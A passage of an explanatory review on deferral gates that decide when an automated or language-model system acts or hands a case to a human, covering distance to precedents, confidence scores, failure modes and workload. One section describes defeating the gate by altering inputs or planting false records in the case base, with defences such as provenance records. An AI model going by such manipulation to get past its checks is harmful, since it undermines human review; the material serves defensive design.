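Suppose clinicians have judged eight changes in a group and called six of them new lines, so r = 7/10. The model calls another change in the group a new line, so the initial chance of error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Clinicians have checked six such calls and overturned one. The estimated chance of error is then (1 + 4 × 0.3)/(6 + 4) = 0.22, so the confidence in this call is 0.78. The confidence in a patient's whole history is the product of the confidences in all its calls, so a history with two calls like this one has a confidence of 0.61.

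If a group has no verdicts, or its verdicts are evenly split, r is 1/2. Confidence therefore starts low for both unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, whereas a distance gate needs two tests to catch them. But the method doesn't measure distance, so it treats all changes in a group as equally comparable, however much the patients differ in other ways.

Clinicians first review the patients with the lowest confidence estimates. Each verdict updates the estimates and goes into the model's prompt as a precedent for later calls. Oni and colleagues simulated this process by revealing the existing verdicts in batches of seven patients. They ran the simulation on 100 cohorts, each with 100 patients drawn at random from the 136, and compared four ways of choosing whom to review. A patient counts as an error if clinicians have not reviewed the patient's history and at least one call in it is wrong.

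| Basis for choosing patients | Share reviewed to reach 5% error | Error after reviewing 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.9% | 21.5% |
| Model's self-reported confidence | 62.2% | 16.1% |
| Clinicians' verdicts on comparable changes | 44.6% | 10.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 4.6% |

Every strategy fed the verdicts back to the model in the same way, so the differences in their results come from which patients they chose. Self-reported confidence did poorly because the model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its calls. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. For example, in the 17 cases where a patient resumed one common pair of drugs, clinicians called it a new line 47% of the time, and these cases accounted for eight of the 56 errors.

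The 5% is a share of the whole cohort. Among the patients left to the model, about 9% still had at least one wrong call. In practice, nobody would know when the true error had reached 5%, so clinicians would have to use the method's own estimate. That estimate typically overstated the error, reaching 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true error was 2.1%. The result also comes from one disease and one model, and the 100 cohorts overlap heavily because they all draw on the same 136 people.

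### Models that decide for themselves

Many systems have no gate and leave the language model to decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this choice. The tasks included predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking and whether a lender would approve a loan. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person.

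In most tests, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule based on past data (for example, lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
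| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%, and none of the models was especially close to it. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that switched models could get a very different gate even if it kept the same instructions.

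The models also misjudged their own accuracy. In 66% of the conditions tested without the figure in the prompt, they behaved as if they were more accurate than they were. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy was 80% on average, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular kinds of case the estimate was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

Stating the costs in the prompt helped most when the model also reasoned at length before choosing. GPT-5-mini then made the lower-cost choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 79%, up from 62%, though these runs used only 50 scenarios per condition. Further training on worked examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate to essentially 100%, including on a task left out of the training. But the examples taught it to take the accuracy from the prompt and multiply the error rate by the cost, and when the prompt omitted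 the accuracy, its rate fell to about 84%. So a model can learn to apply Chow's rule if something else supplies a good estimate of p, and past cases could do that, as they did for the loan applicants.

### Confidence scores trained on graded answers

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small add-on to estimate p directly. The add-on takes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network after it has processed the question and the answer, and converts a weighted sum of them into a probability. It has 2,305 adjustable numbers, which they set using about 75,000 answers that a program had graded as right or wrong.

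They then measured how many of 10,705 new answers they could automate with each score if 95% of the automated answers had to be right. The small, 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of these questions correctly. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a collection where the answer appears in a given passage. The last column shows the same measure on six other collections, where the model was right 65% of the time.

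| Confidence score | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Same, unseen collections |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, reads the hidden state | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Trained, reads only the text (best of three) | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Model grades its answer in a separate call | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Model states its confidence with the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence was useless as a gate because it took only eight different values across all the answers, which left few places to set a threshold. Yet it looked three times better than the trained score on one common measure of calibration. A score that stays close to the average accuracy for every answer will do well on that measure even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

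The trained score's coverage fell by two-thirds on unfamiliar collections. Even that coverage depended on a new threshold, chosen using graded answers from those collections. A shop wouldn't have such answers when a new kind of request first arrives. A larger model might also score its own answers more accurately than this one did.

### Distance and confidence on the same tasks

None of these studies compares distance to past cases with a model's stated confidence or a trained score on the same tasks. Schroeder and colleagues compare different ways of using distance. Oni and colleagues come closest, since they test precedents against stated confidence, but they group the precedents by type. Alves and Vermeersch compare eight confidence scores, none of which involves looking up past cases.

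The results for image classifiers don't settle the question either. Distance usually did worse than the classifier's highest class probability, but that probability was a strong signal, while the stated confidence of language models was weak in both studies that measured it. Distance could therefore be more useful for language models than it was for image classifiers. A fairly simple test using Alves and Vermeersch's data would be to store the hidden states of the graded answers, find the nearest ones to each new answer, and measure how many answers a distance gate could automate at 95% accuracy.

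## How does the gate fail?

A distance gate can fail by letting the system decide a request wrongly, or by sending the clerk a request that the system would have decided correctly. The remedy depends on the cause, which may be a missing feature, a bad past case or the way the case base grows.

### Near a past case but different from it

Two requests can be close together even though they differ in a fact that decides the outcome. This happened with the headphones that smelled of smoke, because the shop's form had no field for smell. No threshold can separate such requests, since requests with identical forms are at distance zero. The shop has to add the missing field, and it will only find out which field is missing if clerks write down their reasons.

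An embedding can cause the same problem even when the input includes the deciding fact. A network trained to tell certain classes apart keeps the features that help with that task and may discard the rest. Inputs that differ only in the discarded features then get almost the same embedding, which researchers call feature collapse.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network that learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and classified 95% of new images correctly. The task did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs, and its embeddings of dog photographs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

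Collapse explains only part of the errors. An embedding may record the difference in only a few of its hundreds of dimensions, where variation in the others hides it. In tests on four ImageNet networks, limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its detection score by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the system will receive.

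Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with text. In one test, the unfamiliar class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar posts scored 88, while detectors trained only on familiar posts scored between 51 and 60.

The usual remedy for collapse is to limit how far the network can shrink or stretch distances. If f(x) and f(y) are the embeddings of inputs x and y, the designer requires

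L · |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|.

The lower limit L prevents collapse, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains. With L = 0.5, two photographs that are 0.8 apart must have embeddings at least 0.4 apart.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compares these two-sided limits with another remedy, which trains the network to reconstruct the input from the embedding. Some features still collapsed completely under the reconstruction method. The two-sided limits reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward alongside its output.

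The limits preserve whatever distance between inputs the designer has chosen, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a good distance is difficult to choose for complex data. Suppose the shop compares photographs pixel by pixel. Two photographs of the same kettle from slightly different angles may then be farther apart than a photograph of an intact kettle and one of a kettle with a hairline crack. An embedding that preserves these distances will place the cracked kettle close to the intact one.

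A designer can't detect collapse from accuracy alone. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that perform equally well, although only one has collapsed features. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes a more direct test, which is to hold out all data with a chosen feature and retrain the network on the rest. The shop could hold out all its fire-damaged goods, retrain the embedding model, and check whether a burned piano lands far from undamaged ones. This test only covers features that somebody thought to hold out.

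### Near a bad precedent

If a clerk decided a past case wrongly, a new request that matches it in every relevant respect can get the wrong decision too. The gate measures only distance, so a wrong precedent lets through as many requests as a correct one.

Spam filters had this problem early on because users sometimes mislabel their mail. *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System* (Delany and Cunningham, 2004) introduces Blame-Based Noise Reduction, a method that removes past cases that cause other cases to be misclassified. Suppose a clerk wrongly refused a refund for a kettle. When the shop tests its past requests against one another, that refusal leads to wrong answers for the five nearest kettle requests, so the method deletes it.

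Such a method can also delete a correct exception. If the clerk refused the refund because the customer had dropped the kettle, and the form doesn't record this, the refusal will look like a mistake. Sending blamed cases to a clerk for review is safer than deleting them automatically. The shop should also measure the benefit of pruning on separate requests, because in Weis's experiment, pruning seemed to work very well until he tried it on new questions.

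Bad examples also distort the boundary of the familiar region. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) studied a monitor that draws the smallest possible boxes around the training embeddings and rejects any image outside them. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Excluding misclassified images when drawing the boxes raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over 54 tests, with almost no change in precision. In a distance gate, an outlier lets through only inputs within τ of it, but those inputs also inherit its decision.

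Another approach is to make the embedding less sensitive to wrong labels. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) does this during training and then measures nearest-neighbour distance between the cleaned embeddings.

A decision can also be right when the clerk makes it and wrong a year later. *An Assessment of Case-Based Reasoning for Spam Filtering* (Delany, Cunningham and Coyle, 2004) compared a case-based filter, ECUE, with naive Bayes. The two performed about equally well in cross-validation, but ECUE seemed to keep up somewhat better as spam changed over time. A case-based filter can use a newly labelled message immediately, without retraining. Somebody still has to label the message, though, and the filter may keep copying the labels of old messages until somebody removes those messages.

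Distance can reveal some of these changes. CADE, a system that Limin Yang and colleagues published in 2021, looks for new kinds of malware. It trains an embedding that places programs from the same malware family close together, then measures how far a new program is from the centre of each family. Some families are more spread out than others, so CADE uses a scaled score:

|distance to the centre − median distance for that family| / typical deviation from that median.

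If a family's median distance is 2 and the typical deviation is 0.5, a program at distance 5 scores 6, because it is six deviations above the median. A program that scores above 3.5 for every family goes to an analyst as a possible new kind.

CADE works when the inputs change, but it can't detect that people have changed their minds about the same inputs, as when the shop shortens its refund period. The remedy is to store the date and policy version with each past case. When the policy changes, the shop can find every precedent that depended on the old rule and remove it or have a clerk check it.

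### Far from past cases but easy

The gate can defer a case unnecessarily when the case is new only in ways that have no bearing on the decision. For example, a shop's first refund request for a green kettle may be far from every past case, but colour doesn't affect whether the shop owes a refund. The gate sends the request to a clerk, who does what the system would have done.

The distance test rejected about half or more of the noise-free radar images, even though the networks classified them well. Rainey and colleagues also tested the networks on 114 real images taken from a much steeper angle. The distance test rejected between 82% and 96% of these, while the networks' accuracy ranged from 26% to 81%. The most accurate network also had the most rejections. Across 50 networks, the share of images accepted was statistically significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of four radar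 datasets, and that correlation was weak (0.36).

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured needless alarms on a wider range of data. They studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which use a table of past cases with known answers to predict the answers for new rows without further training. They collected 14 examples of changed data, including hospital records, bank customers and photographs. They counted seven of the changes as harmless, because the model's accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points or rose, and the other seven as harmful.

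Each monitor examined batches of 128 cases, with its threshold set to give false alarms 5% of the time when nothing had changed. The table shows averages over the seven datasets in each group. Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD, their new method, on two networks, TabPFN and TabICL.

| Monitor | No alarm on harmless changes | Alarm on harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 14% | 86% |
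| Highest class probability | 45% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |

Nearest-neighbour distance detected six of the seven harmful changes at least 95% of the time. But it also flagged every batch in five of the seven harmless ones, including a dataset on which the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still giving the right answers on a set of familiar cases. If the batch resembles the familiar cases, these goals conflict and the network makes more errors on the familiar cases. If the batch is different, the network can achieve both, so a low error on the familiar cases is a warning. The results in the table are somewhat favorable to CALD because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using the changed data, but they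 report similar average performance with one fixed rate.

They also argue mathematically that no monitor that relies only on features can track harm perfectly. The model's error rate depends on how many inputs fall in the region where it makes mistakes. If toasters become much more common than kettles and the system is equally accurate on both, the distribution of the features changes a great deal but the error rate stays the same.

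*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the size of the score is a poor way to recognise harmless novelty in images. Several scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

At the refund desk, the clerk's answers partly solve this problem. Once she has decided the first green kettle case, later ones will have a close precedent, so each harmless new feature causes only one or a few deferrals. The designer could also give colour less weight, but that would hide the difference if a manufacturer later recalled only the green kettles.

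### When the system's decisions become precedents

A gate can become wider over time if the system stores its own decisions as past cases. Suppose that the only precedent is a clerk's refund for a kettle returned on day 12, that 10 days count as a distance of 1, and that τ = 1. A customer returns a kettle on day 21. The distance is 0.9, so the system grants a refund and stores the case. Another customer returns a kettle on day 30, which is 1.8 from the clerk's decision but only 0.9 from the stored case, so the system grants a refund again. If each return comes nine days later than the last, the system's tenth refund is for a kettle returned on day 102, at a distance of 9 from the last case that a human decided. If the refund period ends on day 30, eight of the ten refunds are wrong, even though the measured distance was 0.9 every time.

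n steps can take the system almost n × τ away from the last human decision. The error limit for numeric answers grows in the same way. If each copy of a refund can add an error of up to $5, ten copies in a row can add an error of up to $50.

This would look like progress in the shop's routine statistics. As the system stores more of its own decisions, new requests have closer neighbours, so the average distance falls and coverage rises.

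The remedy is to measure distance only to cases that a human has verified. The return on day 30 would then be at distance 1.8 and go to the clerk. Chernova and Veloso's robot follows this rule because it stores only the teacher's choices. The shop can still log the system's decisions and have a clerk check a sample, and the checked decisions then become valid precedents. A lack of complaints doesn't verify a decision, since customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

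Researchers have found similar loops in language-model agents that store what they learn from tasks for later use. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the problem error reproduction. An agent derives a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, and then derives a rule with the same fault from the results. The error can therefore persist even when the agent no longer reuses the original rule directly. Their remedy is to store only what the agent did and how it turned out, and to work out new guidance for each task. In their tests, this gave a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs and used the fewest model calls on average.

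*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) also found that when an agent retrieves a stored record containing errors, those errors spread to similar tasks. It proposes deleting redundant records and those that have proved unhelpful as examples. These studies concern agents without a distance gate, but the advice to store outcomes rather than conclusions also applies to a case base. For example, "Returned on day 39, refunded by the system, reversed by a manager" is a much safer record than "late kettles get refunds".

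### Errors that repeat

A system with one bad precedent repeats the mistake on every request for which that precedent is the nearest, whereas a clerk who makes random slips on 1% of requests will usually treat the next similar customer correctly. If 1% of the past cases are wrong, the system's error rate may be far from 1%, because some precedents, especially hubs, are the nearest case for many more requests than others are. One wrong decision about a bestselling kettle might be applied to 8% of all requests.

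Calibration does not protect against a bad precedent added later. An error rate that the shop measured in March reflects the case base at that time. If a clerk adds a wrong decision about the bestselling kettle in April, the error rate can jump overnight even if the requests and the threshold stay the same.

Random checks find the most damaging precedents but miss many smaller ones. If a precedent determines a share s of the requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one of them is

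1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 200 requests, this chance is 87% for a precedent that determines 1% of requests and 18% for one that determines 0.1%. At 100,000 requests a year, the second precedent would still affect about 100 customers. The shop could also have a clerk review each precedent once the system has copied it ten times, which would cover every heavily used precedent.

Using several neighbours helps too, because two correct precedents can outvote a wrong one. But if a clerk misunderstood a rule and refused thirty kettles in one afternoon, the three nearest neighbours may all contain the same mistake. The system should count only one vote per clerk per day, or apply a similar limit.

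Repeated errors are at least easy to correct. If the system records which precedent it copied each time, the shop can remove the bad one, list every customer it affected, and reverse the decisions. The shop would have no such list if a neural network had learned from the wrong example.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Critics think the gate fails at both short and long distances because it measures how unfamiliar a request is, while the shop wants to know whether the decision will be wrong.

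The argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is slightly different. It concerns detectors that are supposed to tell whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Distance to past cases can't settle that, because the answer also depends on what inputs from other sources look like:

odds that x is new = (density of new inputs at x / density of past inputs at x) × overall odds of a new input.

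Suppose past inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. An input at −3 is far from most past inputs, but it is about 3,000 times more likely to be of the old kind than the new kind. An input at 1.5 is closer to most past inputs, but it is 2.7 times more likely to be new.

This objection is only a limited problem for a distance gate. The input at −3 has few precedents nearby, which is a good reason to defer it to a human whatever its source. The system needs a close enough precedent to copy a decision, and the source of the input matters only indirectly.

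Guérin and colleagues' argument is more relevant because it concerns wrong decisions. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in the median test, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately altered images, it tended to miss more errors and also rejected many images the networks had classified correctly.

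Guérin and colleagues also question whether there is a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar. As they brightened images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar. Their ranking of six monitors changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of unfamiliar images.

Supporters of distance have good replies to parts of this. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the principle that uncertainty due to missing data should fall when that data is added. Distance has this property, because adding a past case can shorten the distance to the nearest one but never lengthen it, while a classifier's confidence has no such guarantee. The argument requires an embedding that hasn't collapsed, and supporters generally see a poor embedding as something to fix. For example, *Don't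 Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that training a model to pack each class tightly together makes detection worse. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, adds that nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumptions about the shape of the data.

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran investigated a benchmark of scanned documents on which nearest-neighbour distance scored only 63. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the model had trained on memos and they were among the stored examples, so a short distance was correct. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 92. Still, in 19 corrected tests, no detector that had seen only familiar data matched a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

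*CORE* (2026) accepts part of the criticism and tries to repair the score. Distance in a full embedding mixes the classifier's confidence with the input's resemblance to the training data, so the method scores the two separately. However, combining signals doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, adding a distance score to a confidence score helped some networks on images of textures but brought no clear advantage on two other collections.

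In the radar study, the networks were 10 to 24 percentage points more accurate on real images taken at the usual angles when the distance test accepted the image, but there was no consistent advantage on clean simulated images. Distance can therefore help to rank the risk of error in one kind of data and be nearly useless in another. The shop has to use graded decisions to find out which situation it is in, because the distances alone won't show it.

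### Deliberate manipulation

Some customers have a reason to make an unusual request look routine. How much they would have to change the request depends on K, the largest factor by which the embedding can magnify a change in the input.

Suppose the embedding of an input x is at distance D from its nearest past case, with D greater than τ. Somebody changes the input to x′. The embedding then moves by at most K · |x′ − x|. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any past case is still at least

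D − K · |x′ − x|.

To get inside the threshold, this has to fall below τ, so the change must be larger than

(D − τ) / K.

With hand-chosen features, the designer can calculate K exactly. If a difference in price has a weight of 4 and a scale of $50, each dollar adds √4/50 = 0.04 to the distance. If a request has D = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, a customer who can change only the price must change it by more than 0.6/0.04 = $15 to bring D below τ.

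For a deep network, K is often far too large for the guarantee to be useful. Each layer can stretch the output of the layer before it, and the limits multiply. If each of 20 layers stretches distances by a factor of up to 1.5, the overall limit is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the smallest change that the bound rules out shrinks to less than 0.0002. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a large K. When two classes differ only in a small detail, the network has to magnify that detail to separate them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that with a large constant, small changes in the input can cause drastic changes in the features. The true K may be well below the product of the layers' limits, because the layers don't all stretch the same directions, but it is hard to calculate for a large network.

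Shrinking the embedding doesn't solve this, because halving every number in it also halves D, τ and K, so the bound stays the same. Strict limits on stretching can even bring back feature collapse, since *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* shows that a smaller constant concentrates the data more tightly around its mean. The network needs both a low K and a reasonably high L. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes networks whose design guarantees both limits.

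With both limits, the guarantee no longer depends on where the embedding places the input. If the input itself is at least δ from every past case, then D is at least L · δ, and the change must be larger than (L · δ − τ)/K. For example, with L = 0.5, δ = 2, τ = 0.3 and K = 2, the change must be larger than 0.35.

The bound doesn't cover requests that are already within τ. It also limits the size of a change without checking whether the facts are true, and a false delivery date may be a very small change. The shop should take dates, prices and account histories from its own records wherever it can, so that customers can't alter them.

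Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, was an early attempt to use neighbours as a defence against altered inputs and a forerunner of today's distance tests. It finds the training examples nearest to an input at every layer of the network and checks whether their labels match the network's answer. An altered input might resemble one class at the final layer but a different class at earlier ones, and this disagreement lowers the method's confidence. A year later, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner showed that altered inputs could still mislead the method, so it is not a dependable defence.

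### Protecting the case base

The bound on manipulation assumes that the past cases stay the same. An attacker who adds a single false record close to a request can reduce the request's distance to almost zero without changing the request. Anyone who can write to the case base can therefore control both what the gate accepts and what the system decides. The planted cache answers in *Similarity Is Not Validity* are a version of this problem.

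The basic protection is to let a request become a precedent only after an authorised clerk has decided it. Text from a customer should never enter the case base by itself. Before adding a precedent, the shop can also run last month's requests with and without it and count how many decisions change. If one new refund would have changed 40 decisions, a second clerk should review it before the shop adds it.

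The shop also needs to know the provenance of each case, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. A useful record includes:

- who made the decision, and whether that person examined the request or only approved the system's suggestion;
- the date and the version of the refund policy;
- which facts came from the customer and which from the shop's records;
- any later correction, with the original entry kept.

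The threshold, the feature weights and the embedding model need the same protection, because anyone who can raise τ can open the gate without adding a case. With these records, the shop can also undo damage it discovers late. If it learns that a stranger has been using a clerk's account, it can remove all precedents from that account, find the decisions that relied on them, and recalibrate the threshold on the remaining cases.

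## When does handing a case to a human improve the outcome?

Most remedies for a failing gate end with a clerk reviewing the request. That helps only if she does better on the deferred requests than the system would have, and by enough to justify the cost of her time.

The cost rule used for setting the threshold assumed that the clerk is always right. Let h be the probability that she decides a deferred request wrongly. With $200 for an error and $5 for her time, acting is cheaper than deferring when

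(1 − p) × 200 < 5 + h × 200.

If h is 1%, the right-hand side is $7, and p must exceed 0.965 instead of 0.975. The limit is 1 − 5/200 − h, so each percentage point of human error lowers it by 0.01. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju leave h out of their rule for language models because they treat the human's recorded decision as correct.

The value of h has to be measured on the deferred requests rather than taken from the clerk's average, because a clerk who gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong may get 20% of the strange ones wrong. At 20%, the limit falls to 0.775. In the invented calibration figures, the system was right on about 80% of the requests that lay farther than 0.4 from any past case. Acting on one of those has an expected cost of $40, while deferring it costs $5 + $40 = $45. The gate would therefore send the clerk requests that the system should keep. A shop in this position should probably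 look for someone better qualified, since the clerk and the system each get about 20% of these requests wrong.

### Cases that are hard for both

People often find unusual cases hard too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that junior specialists working without AI diagnosed rare diseases less reliably than common ones.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured the overlap between human and machine errors. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs contain no animal. A model classified each photograph as empty or not, and deferred when its score fell within a middle range. The model was correct on 97.8% of the test photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

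Bondi and colleagues then showed 198 people recruited online 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly. When the participants could not see the model's answer, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. Reweighting these figures to the model's success rate of 57.7% gives the participants an accuracy of about 60%, so deferral would have gained only about two percentage points on these photographs. The participants had brief training, and experienced volunteers might have done better. Still, Bondi and colleagues had designed the gate using volunteers' old labels, which were right 96.1% of the time across all photographs but were weak evidence of how a new group would do on the hardest 1%.

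Human and AI errors don't always overlap so much. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI with one emergency physician reading chest X-rays, using CT scans as the reference. Counting a finding as present if either reader reported it would have caught 90.0% of true findings, but reduced the share of clear results correctly reported as clear from 97.0%, for the AI alone, to 90.0%. Requiring both readers to agree would have raised that share to 99.5% but caught only 45.0% of findings. The combined figures were calculated from separate readings, so they don't show what the physician would have done after seeing the AI's answer.

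### The workload

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a day and 2% of them are new in kind. The gate defers 90% of the new ones and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. The clerks then receive

0.9 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,800 = 180 + 490 = 670 requests.

Of these, 490 are needless, and the gate lets through 20 requests of a new kind undetected. If a clerk can review 60 requests a day, the work takes just over 11 clerks. The table shows how the workload changes when new kinds of request are rarer or more common.

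| Share new in kind | Deferred per day | New requests among those deferred | New requests missed | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 517 | 18 (3%) | 2 | 8.6 |
| 2% | 670 | 180 (27%) | 20 | 11.2 |
| 4% | 840 | 360 (43%) | 40 | 14.0 |

When new kinds of request become ten times rarer, the shop still needs more than three-quarters of the staff, because most of the work comes from false alarms on ordinary requests. A clerk who sees one new kind of request among thirty deferred ones will also have trouble staying alert for it.

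Whether deferral is worth the money depends on how much an error costs. Suppose the system would decide every new request wrongly, and that clerks and system are equally accurate on ordinary ones. At 2%, the 670 reviews cost $3,350. If an error costs $200, preventing 17 errors covers the reviews, so deferral is worthwhile even if the clerks get 90% of the new requests wrong. If an error costs $20, the clerks have to prevent 168 of the 180 possible errors, so they can get only about 7% of the new requests wrong.

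The estimates for the camera-trap project were much better. Bondi and colleagues chose a gate that defers 1% of photographs. They estimate that this would leave people about 1,000 photographs a month to check instead of 109,000, and cut the work from 302 hours to about three.

### Queues and delay

Twelve clerks can review 720 requests a day, which is enough on an ordinary day. In January, 4% of requests are of a new kind and 840 arrive for review each day, so the backlog grows by 120 a day. After 30 working days it reaches 3,600, and a request that arrives then waits five days for review.

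Waiting makes deferral more expensive. If each day of delay costs the shop $2 in lost goodwill, a five-day wait raises the cost of deferral from $5 to $15, and with h at 1% the limit on p falls from 0.965 to 0.915. The system should therefore keep some borderline requests in a busy week that it should send to a clerk in a quiet one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models with a limited number of expert reviewers, and lets the cost of deferral vary with the state of the queue.

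Loosening the gate this way is risky. The January queue is long because unfamiliar requests are arriving, and the estimate of p is least reliable for those requests. A shop that has certified a threshold should not exceed it to clear a backlog. It can shorten the queue more safely by hiring temporary clerks or putting the expensive requests first.

A long queue may also raise h. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy improves with practice and then falls with fatigue. Its method, FALCON, sends hard cases to the reviewer while she is fresh and leaves later ones to the AI once she is very tired. The reviewers are simulated, so the experiments test the scheduling, not how quickly real people tire.

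The shop also needs a rule for requests that are waiting for a clerk. A refund desk, unlike a car at speed, can pause safely. Meanwhile, the system can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking for a photograph or telling the customer to keep the damaged kettle. A request that has waited too long should go to a supervisor. If the system instead pays every refund that has waited for a week, it is accepting them all after a delay, and customers will learn to send strange requests in January. If it refuses them all, people with unusual but valid claims lose their money.

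### Learning to defer

A distance gate uses no information about the person who receives the deferred cases. *Learning to defer* trains the gate on that person's strengths as well as the machine's. Bondi and colleagues trace the approach to work by two groups. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed deferring selectively to make a classifier's decisions more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag devised a training objective that lets one model learn to predict and to defer together.

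The training data consist of past inputs, the person's decision on each and the right answer. From these, the gate learns where the person tends to beat the machine. With the shop's costs, it should defer when

(chance that the clerk is right) − (chance that the system is right) > 5/200 = 0.025.

This is the same cost rule, but with a separate h for each request. Four invented requests show how its result can differ from that of a distance gate with τ = 0.3.

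| Request | Distance | System right | Clerk right | Distance gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty kettle | 0.05 | 99% | 99% | act | act |
| Opened headphones | 0.08 | 60% | 85% | act | defer |
| Handbag, possibly counterfeit | 0.40 | 80% | 78% | defer | act |
| Burned piano | 0.90 | 30% | 90% | defer | defer |

The learned gate sends the headphones request to the clerk, who can phone the customer. It keeps the handbag request, because the clerk can't recognise a counterfeit either. If the shop employed a handbag specialist, the gate could learn to send that request to her. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests such routing with three experts built from human labels of CIFAR-10 images, with noise added so that each expert was reliable only on certain classes. The learned method picked experts who were right much more often than those picked by a gate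 that sent every low-confidence image to a random expert.

A learned gate is unreliable for requests unlike any past case, such as the burned piano. The percentages in the piano's row are invented, and a real shop couldn't estimate them because neither the system nor the clerk has ever decided such a request. The gate would still produce an answer by extrapolating from kettles and headphones. A designer can combine the gate with a distance limit, deferring every request beyond the limit and using the gate where past cases are dense. Training the gate also requires the clerk's decisions on requests that the system would normally handle itself, and the gate goes out of date when she leaves.

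### CoDoC and its successors

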